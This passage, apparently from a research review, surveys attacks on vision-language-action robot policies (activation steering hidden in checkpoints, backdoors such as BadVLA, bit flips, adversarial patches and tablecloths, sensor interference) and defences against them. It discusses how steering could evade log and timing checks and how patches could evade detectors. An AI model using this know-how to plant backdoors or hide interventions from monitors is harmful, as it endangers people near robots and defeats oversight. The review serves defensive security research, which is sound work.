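Tampering with the checkpoint, the file that stores the weights, can achieve the same thing in advance. Many network layers multiply their input x by a weight matrix W and add a fixed bias b. Adding a steering vector to the output is then the same as changing the bias:

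(Wx + b) + αv = Wx + (b + αv)

An operator who installed this checkpoint would run the steered policy without any extra code. The attacker wouldn't need access to the robot afterwards.

An attacker could also hide the activation change in a steering or monitoring tool. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) hides a harmful intervention in a sparse autoencoder, an add-on network that breaks a language model's activations into more interpretable parts. Robot operators who use steering tools made by others could face a similar risk, though the experiments did not involve robots.

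Changing the activations may add little for someone who controls the robot's computer, because they could ignore the policy and send commands straight to the motors. In the replay experiment on the UR10e, the arm went to the recorded position whatever the camera showed, so playing back the recorded commands would probably have had much the same effect.

Steering is more useful to an attacker if the policy still responds to the scene, because the policy then handles the difficult reaching and grasping. Grant and colleagues tested five VLAs without an instruction and found that editing the activations at the instruction's position could restore the choice of goal in four of them. But an attacker with access to the computer running the policy could rewrite the instruction instead.

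For an attacker, the clearest advantage of changing activations is concealment. The logs would contain unaltered camera images, the original instruction, and the policy's own commands. A check that compares the policy's output with the commands reaching the motors would find no mismatch. The attack would also be hard to detect from timing, since steering lengthened each run of π0.5 from 134 to 136.4 milliseconds in tests by Lei and colleagues.

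Miao and colleagues warn that a steered policy is hard to distinguish from an unmodified one by its actions alone, and that the same method could steer a robot towards failure. They recommend recording any steering as part of the policy's specification and monitoring the robot's outputs. It is still unclear how well a hostile version would escape notice, since a robot that keeps failing will attract attention even if its logs look normal.

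An attacker could reduce that attention by intervening only occasionally. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) pairs a linear observer, which reads a feature such as grasp type from the activations, with a controller that adds a vector to change that feature. An attacker could use the same method to change a robot's activations only when a chosen situation arose.

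Concealment is more useful to an attacker who can tamper with a checkpoint or an add-on but has no access once the robot is running than to one with full control of the computer, who could falsify the logs as well.

### Backdoors and bit faults

A backdoor is a change to the weights that makes a policy misbehave only when a trigger appears. The backdoor in *BadVLA* (2025) works through the policy's internal features. Training first separates the features of inputs containing the trigger from those of clean inputs, then teaches the policy to make wrong movements when the trigger's features appear. The attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time and barely reduced success on tasks without the trigger.

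In this setting, a customer pays another company to train the policy. The attacker needs access to the training, but afterwards only has to get the trigger in front of the camera. The attack therefore requires deep access, like a representation-space attack, but is as easy to deliver as an input attack. Triggers can also be non-visual. In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026), the trigger is an altered reading of the robot's joint positions, which the attacker would have to feed to the policy.

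Faults in a computer's memory can change a policy's weights after the operator has installed it. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), one to five flipped bits were enough to attack policies that output movements directly, while flow-matching policies took about 100 to 300. The damaging bits were concentrated in a few layers that generate the action. On a real robot, π0.5 failed all 20 trials after changes that emulated 100 flips. Because the flips were emulated, the trials don't show how easily an attacker could cause them in a robot's hardware. *FlipVLA* (2026) uses bit flips to plant a backdoor, so an attacker may not need to take part in training.

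## Do the attacks survive physical conditions and defences?

Patches and sensor interference have made real robots fail most of their trials, but nearly all the evidence that attacks transfer between unrelated policies comes from simulation. Defences can restore much of the lost performance, though some do much worse against kinds of attack they weren't trained on, or when the attacker optimises a new patch against the defended policy.

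### What changes when the patch is a real object

A digital patch can replace the same block of pixels in every frame. A printed patch stays in one place in the room, so its shape, size and colours in the image depend on the camera's angle and the light. The arm and other objects can hide part of it. A second camera on the robot's wrist sees the patch from a viewpoint that moves with the arm. The robot also acts many times in a trial, so it may recover from a patch that disturbs only a few steps.

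Attackers can take some of this into account during optimisation. For OAPA, the patch attack made on FastWAM's action expert, Liu, Lin and colleagues calculated where a flat square on the table would appear in each camera. They then drew each pixel of the patch only if nothing stood in front of it:

pixel = patch colour if the patch is nearer to the camera than the rest of the scene, otherwise the scene's own colour

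Xu and colleagues couldn't calculate how one patch would look in both cameras, so they used a separate patch for each camera in their EDPA experiments. The results show how a policy reacts when both images are disturbed, but an attacker couldn't reproduce them by placing one printed patch on a table.

The patch's position matters a great deal. Liu, Lin and colleagues took a finished OAPA patch from beneath the object the robot had to handle and moved it to three other places on the tabletop. The table shows average success rates in simulation, with 400 trials for each policy and position.

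| Policy | No patch | Random noise under the object | OAPA patch elsewhere | OAPA patch under the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (surrogate) | 95.5% | 62.25% | 76–85.25% | 35.25% |
| LaWAM | 99% | 92.25% | 80.25–91.25% | 41.75% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86% | 76.75–88% | 41.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.5% | 75.25–86.25% | 49.25% |
| π0 | 93% | 76.25% | 50–77% | 24.25% |

When the optimised patch was placed away from the object, it did roughly as much damage as a noise patch beneath the object, except in the centre of the table, where it halved π0's success. The experiment didn't test noise patches away from the object, so it's unclear how much of the damage there came from optimisation. Still, an attacker who doesn't know which object the robot will pick up would lose most of the effect.

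An attacker who does know could choose which part of a task to disrupt. In six two-object tasks, Liu, Lin and colleagues put the patch beneath the second object. The robots completed only 10 of 300 trials, and in 87% of the failures they had already handled the first object correctly. This suggests that the patch mainly disrupts the handling of whatever sits on it. However, a robot that handles objects in order would often finish the first one before failing anyway, so testing a noise patch beneath the second object would have made the result more convincing.

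### One tablecloth, two cameras

A larger object can disturb the robot from more positions. *RefCloth* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) optimised a tablecloth pattern against OpenVLA-OFT, then used the same cloth against π0 and π0.5. Its feature-guided loss measures how far the pattern moves OpenVLA-OFT's last-layer features for its action tokens.

The experiment compared the cloth with a plain one and with three random patterns of similar strength and smoothness. The table shows average success over the four LIBERO suites.

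| Cloth | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.75% | 94% |
| Plain | 75.75% | 92.75% |
| Random pattern | 56% | 86.4% |
| RefCloth | 13.25% | 49% |

For π0, a plain cloth lowered the success rate by 14 points, a random pattern lowered it by about 20 more, and optimising the pattern lowered it by a further 43. For π0.5, nearly all of the drop came from optimisation. The π0.5 result is strong evidence of transfer, because the surrogate came from a different lineage and π0.5 had resisted feature-guided patches in tests by Pang and colleagues.

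The size of the cloth explains part of this. When Liu, Li and colleagues used EDPA's loss, π0's success was 49.25% with ordinary patches and 14.25% with a tablecloth. π0.5's success was 68.25% with patches and 57% with a cloth. RefCloth's own loss was hardly better than EDPA's on π0 and moderately better on π0.5. Shifting, rotating and mirroring the pattern during optimisation helped the attack more, lowering π0.5's average success by a further 31.5 points. This makes sense because the arm keeps covering and uncovering different parts of the cloth.

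The wrist camera makes a physical object more dangerous than tests on a single view suggest. On LIBERO-Object, the cloth filled about 12% of the main camera's image and 34% of the wrist camera's. Liu, Li and colleagues then let π0.5 see the pattern in only one view and a plain cloth in the other:

- plain cloth in both views: 98% success
- RefCloth in the main view only: 88%
- RefCloth in the wrist view only: 75%
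- RefCloth in both views: 34%

If the two disturbances had acted independently, success with both would have been about 67%. The policy can apparently use one clean view to compensate for a disturbed one, but a physical object can disturb both views at once.

In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with EDPA patches on OpenVLA-OFT. On LIBERO-Long, the policy's success rate was 68.4% with a patch in the main view, 48.2% with one in the wrist view, and 10% with both. Xu and colleagues had suggested that extra cameras make a policy more robust. That may be true of attacks on one camera, but the suggestion is less reassuring when the same object appears in every view.

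All the RefCloth trials ran in simulation, and even a change of rendering software affected the attack. The renderer used for optimisation and LIBERO's renderer drew the same plain cloth slightly differently, which shifted the surrogate's features by 9% to 26%. When Liu, Li and colleagues removed this shift from the loss, the optimised cloth's extra damage to π0.5 rose from 27.6 to 39.6 points, averaged over four runs. Ink, folds and room lighting would probably change the features more than the switch of renderer did, and nobody yet knows how much of the effect a printed cloth would keep.

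### Tests on real robots

Many of the patches made from photographs of real robots were tested only in simulation. Only a few studies ran an attack against a moving arm.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues printed EDPA patches and placed them in front of a PiPER arm controlled by π0, while varying the camera viewpoints and object positions. Average success over four tasks fell from 68% to 20.3%, with 100 trials per task. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, a UPA patch reduced OpenVLA's success at putting a toy duck in a bowl from 19 of 20 trials to 5 of 20. Neither paper reports a random-patch control for these experiments.

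Liu, Lin and colleagues also printed two OAPA patches and found that both disrupted a real robot's tasks. Their main text gives no success rates for these trials, so we can't compare how strong the patches were in print and in simulation.

An attacker can also interfere with the robot's sensors. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Menace*, tested six ways to disturb a camera, including lasers, projected light, electromagnetic interference and ultrasound that blurs the picture. These attacks change the robot's input but need no surrogate, because they aren't optimised on a model's gradients. They remove or corrupt visual information that any policy needs. The attacker can switch them on and off, but must bring equipment close to the robot.

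On a real Franka arm moving a block, each policy had ten trials without an attack and ten with each of the six camera attacks:

| Policy | No attack | All six camera attacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 5 of 10 | 0 of 60 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 8 of 10 | 1 of 60 |
| π0 | 10 of 10 | 11 of 60 |
| π0-FAST | 10 of 10 | 0 of 60 |

Attacks aren't always weaker on a real robot than in simulation. Under projected light at the highest simulated intensity, π0 had an average success rate of 91.2%, but on the real arm it completed one trial in ten. Lu, Chen and colleagues write that the real and simulated results agree closely, but this isn't true for π0. The real policies had learned the task from about an hour of recorded demonstrations, which may have made them more fragile. The simulated interference may also have been too mild.

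The same study interfered with the microphone that received the robot's instructions. Inaudible noise that blocked the instruction reduced π0 to 0 of 10 completed trials, while OpenVLA-OFT still completed 7. With a false spoken command to stay still, π0 completed 9 trials and OpenVLA-OFT completed none.

### Training the encoder to ignore patches

Defences can change the vision encoder's weights, inspect its features while the robot runs, or check the action before the arm carries it out. Xu and colleagues took the first approach. They fine-tuned OpenVLA's encoder to give a patched image almost the same features that the original encoder gave the clean one, while leaving the features of clean images unchanged:

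loss = ‖new(clean) − original(clean)‖² + ‖new(patched) − original(clean)‖²

Here "new" and "original" are the two encoders, and the two terms had equal weight. If a patch moves the features by 10 units before training and 4 afterwards, the second term falls from 100 to 16. The language model and action head can stay unchanged because they still receive the kind of features they learned to use. Xu and colleagues kept producing EDPA patches during training, regularly restarting them from noise, so that the encoder would learn to ignore more than one pattern.

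The table shows OpenVLA's failure rates, averaged over the four LIBERO suites.

| Patch | Original encoder | Fine-tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 26.8% |
| Random noise | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| EDPA | 100% | 65.8% |
| UPA | 97.4% | 61.4% |
| UADA | 97.4% | 78.3% |

Training on EDPA patches almost eliminated the damage from random noise. It also helped against the two action-guided attacks, UPA and UADA, although it used neither. Optimised patches still caused most trials to fail, and on LIBERO-Long the robot failed at least 86.7% of trials under every optimised attack.

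Lu, Chen and colleagues trained policies on images with simulated sensor interference, again testing them only in simulation. OpenVLA's average success under medium ultrasound blur rose from almost zero to 44.4%, while its success without an attack fell by about three percentage points. Success under projected light rose only from 42.5% to 45.2%. The training had included both kinds of interference, so training on an attack does not always protect a policy against it.

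### Copying robustness from one policy to another

Fine-tuning every policy against patches takes a lot of computing. Zhang, Yang and colleagues asked whether one policy's defence could protect another. They fine-tuned the encoder of a policy for one set of tasks, recorded how its weights changed, and added that change to a policy for different tasks:

new encoder weights = target's weights + (defended source's weights − original source's weights)

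Moving a change from one encoder to another works only if a given weight has the same role in both. In each experiment, the policies had the same encoder design and started from the same weights, much like the language models between which soft prompts transferred. Zhang, Yang and colleagues never moved a change between different architectures.

OpenVLA-OFT was tested with EDPA patches in both camera views. The old patches were optimised on the undefended policy, and the new ones on the defended policy.

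| Defence | Goal, old patches | Goal, new patches | Long, old patches | Long, new patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 22.2% | 10% | 10% |
| Change copied from a Spatial policy | 87.2% | 72.6% | 68.6% | 34.6% |
| Combined change from Spatial and Object policies | 95.4% | 81.2% | 79.4% | 46.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the target's own tasks | 96.2% | 85.4% | 85.2% | 43.8% |

A combined change protected the target about as well as fine-tuning on its own tasks. But all three defences were much weaker on LIBERO-Long once the attacker optimised new patches, so the results with old patches make the defences look stronger than they are.

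The two changes were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.094, so simply averaging them produces a weaker change. The average of two perpendicular changes of length 10, for example, has a length of only about 7. Zhang, Yang and colleagues rescaled the average to the typical length of the originals, which raised success on LIBERO-Goal under the old patches from 76.6% to 95.4%. Adding both changes in full made the combined change too large and lowered success to 74.2%.

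The copied defence also keeps the original's weaknesses, so copying one defence to many policies could give them all the same ones. On OpenVLA, a change learned against EDPA raised success under EDPA from zero to 59.2% on LIBERO-Goal, but success was only 2% under AGSD, an attack that disrupts attention. A change learned with a different training method, SARF, gave 72.4% success under EDPA and 71.8% under AGSD.

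On the real PiPER arm, the copied defence raised π0's success rate under printed patches from 20.3% to 45.8%, close to the 48.5% from fine-tuning on each task. Without a patch, the undefended robot succeeded in 68% of trials. The physical tests didn't include the defended policy without a patch, so they don't show whether the defence reduced ordinary performance. In simulation without an attack, the defence lowered π0's success rate on LIBERO-Long from 81% to 75.8%.

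### Checking what the camera shows against the robot's joints

A patch can change the visual features a policy uses to detect its own arm, but it can't falsify the arm's joint readings. *Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* detects attacks by comparing the two. It uses the joint readings, the arm's known shape and the camera's calibration to calculate which squares of the image should contain the arm, then estimates from the policy's visual features where the arm seems to be.

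For this estimate, the researchers recorded the typical features of the arm and of the background in clean images. Each square receives a score:

arm-likeness = distance from typical background features − distance from typical arm features

The distances take account of how much each kind of feature normally varies. The defence converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and measures how far the weight lies from the arm's true position:

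mismatch = √( sum over squares of weight × (distance from the expected arm)² )

If all the weight is on the expected arm, the mismatch is 0. If a tenth of it is on a patch ten squares away, the mismatch is √(0.1 × 100), or about 3.2 squares. When the mismatch is too large, the defence finds the squares outside the arm that contribute most to it and stops the encoder from attending to them.

On individual simulator frames, the check separated attacked from clean images well. For every attack on either policy, a randomly chosen attacked frame had a higher mismatch than a clean one at least 95% of the time, averaged over the suites. The attacks included an image of a second robot arm, which vision-only detectors often missed. One vision-only detector did slightly better than the check on the optimised patches for π0, so the joint readings helped most when the disturbance looked natural.

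The defence also worked while the robot was moving. Against VLA-Hijack, the patch meant to hide the arm and offer a substitute, it raised average success in simulation from 2% to 62.3% for OpenVLA and from 21.3% to 89.3% for π0. Without an attack, it changed average success by less than half a percentage point. In the duck task on a real robot, the defence detected the patch in all 20 attacked trials, and the robot completed 16 of them, compared with 5 without the defence.

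The researchers then tried to evade their own check with two modified versions of UADA. One preserved the features of the robot's arm, as described earlier. The other was designed, using full knowledge of the detector, to keep the mismatch low while disrupting the robot's actions. The patch remained strong when evasion was given little emphasis, but the detector caught it. More emphasis on evasion made the patch harder to detect, but it then did little more damage than random noise.

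This is encouraging, but both evasion tests used OpenVLA, one LIBERO suite and one action-guided attack. The researchers acknowledge that a patch might still evade the check if it confuses the policy about an object while leaving the arm's features intact. RefCloth and OAPA would be useful tests of this. With RefCloth in view, π0.5 sometimes put milk in the basket instead of ketchup, an error that needn't involve confusion about where the arm is. The check also depends on untampered joint readings and accurate camera calibration, and it may get less information from a wrist camera, which shows little of the arm.

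### A guarantee against bounded patches

Tests against known attacks can't rule out a stronger one. *CertVLA* (2026) instead gives a mathematical guarantee for any patch or texture within a limited region of the image, however the attacker made it.

The method covers parts of the image with a fixed set of masks, arranged so that at least one hides the whole attack, and compares the actions the policy would choose. The defender doesn't know which mask hides the attack. The method trusts the action predicted under one mask only if the prediction stays consistent when it adds each possible second mask in turn. At least one of those second masks hides the whole attack, so the trusted action must agree with a prediction made with the attack hidden.

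A classifier can check whether two labels match, but robot movements vary continuously, so *CertVLA* measures how much the actions under each pair of masks normally differ on clean images and allows for that variation. If every decision in a trial passes, the robot is guaranteed to carry out only actions consistent with attack-free predictions throughout the trial.

The robot can still fail its task despite the guarantee, because covering part of the image may hide the object, and a prediction can be wrong even without an attack. A mask that hides an OAPA patch would probably also hide the object on top of it. Masks large enough to hide a tablecloth that fills a third of the wrist image would leave the policy much less of the image to use.

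Running the policy many times also takes a lot of computation. With nine masks, the method could need 45 predictions for a single decision, 9 with one mask and 36 with two. *Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* cites this as a reason to prefer its own check, which needs less computation but offers no comparable guarantee.

### Is misalignment a natural defence?

Misaligned interfaces between modules might protect a robot policy, as the later version of the paper by Gupta and colleagues suggests, but this depends on what the attacker can change.

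Suppose a developer rotates the visual tokens that leave OpenVLA's projector and adjusts the language model to compensate. As in the two-model example, this would probably stop a copied steering vector from working, but not a patch. Changing the interface between the projector and the language model would block a patch only if it changed how the policy responds to the patched image.

Differences between encoders seem to protect some existing policies, since the encoder attack TAPDreamer had little effect on policies with other encoders. But when developers reuse a public encoder, misaligned representations deeper in the policy may not help, because the attack has already altered the encoder's output.

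A different design doesn't guarantee safety either. A developer who relied on one for protection would have been wrong about both OAPA and RefCloth.

Training encoders to resist attacks may also make their remaining weaknesses more alike. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, studied this in systems that answer questions about photographs. They kept the projector and language model fixed and swapped the vision encoder between ordinary CLIP and three versions trained to resist attacks (FARE, TeCoA and SimCLIP). The attacks made faint changes to the whole image and succeeded when a previously correct answer became wrong.

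| Encoder used to make the attack | Success on CLIP | Success on FARE | Success on TeCoA | Success on SimCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 35% | 0% | 0.6% | 0% |
| FARE | 2.2% | 13.8% | 7% | 11.6% |
| TeCoA | 0.8% | 6.4% | 13.8% | 6.2% |
| SimCLIP | 2.4% | 11.8% | 6% | 12.8% |

Robust training clearly helped, since even with full access, an attack succeeded on a robust encoder less than 14% of the time. Attacks made on ordinary CLIP almost never worked on the robust encoders, but attacks made on one robust encoder succeeded on the others 6% to 12% of the time, which is 43% to 91% of the success rate with full access.

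Wang, Zheng and colleagues found much higher transfer between purifiers, which are meant to remove an attack from an image before the image reaches a classifier. An ordinary attack on the classifier succeeded 25.7% of the time on average. When they optimised the attack through one purifier, it succeeded 80.4% of the time across eight others and the unprotected classifier. Every purifier was paired with the same classifier, which made transfer easier than it would be between complete systems.

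They recommend that developers strengthen each defence and also make defences fail in different ways. Their experiments used still images rather than robots, but a similar risk could arise if many robot developers adopted the same public robust encoder or copied the same defence update into all their policies. An attacker could then use the public version as a surrogate, and one successful adversarial patch might work on robots from several companies.
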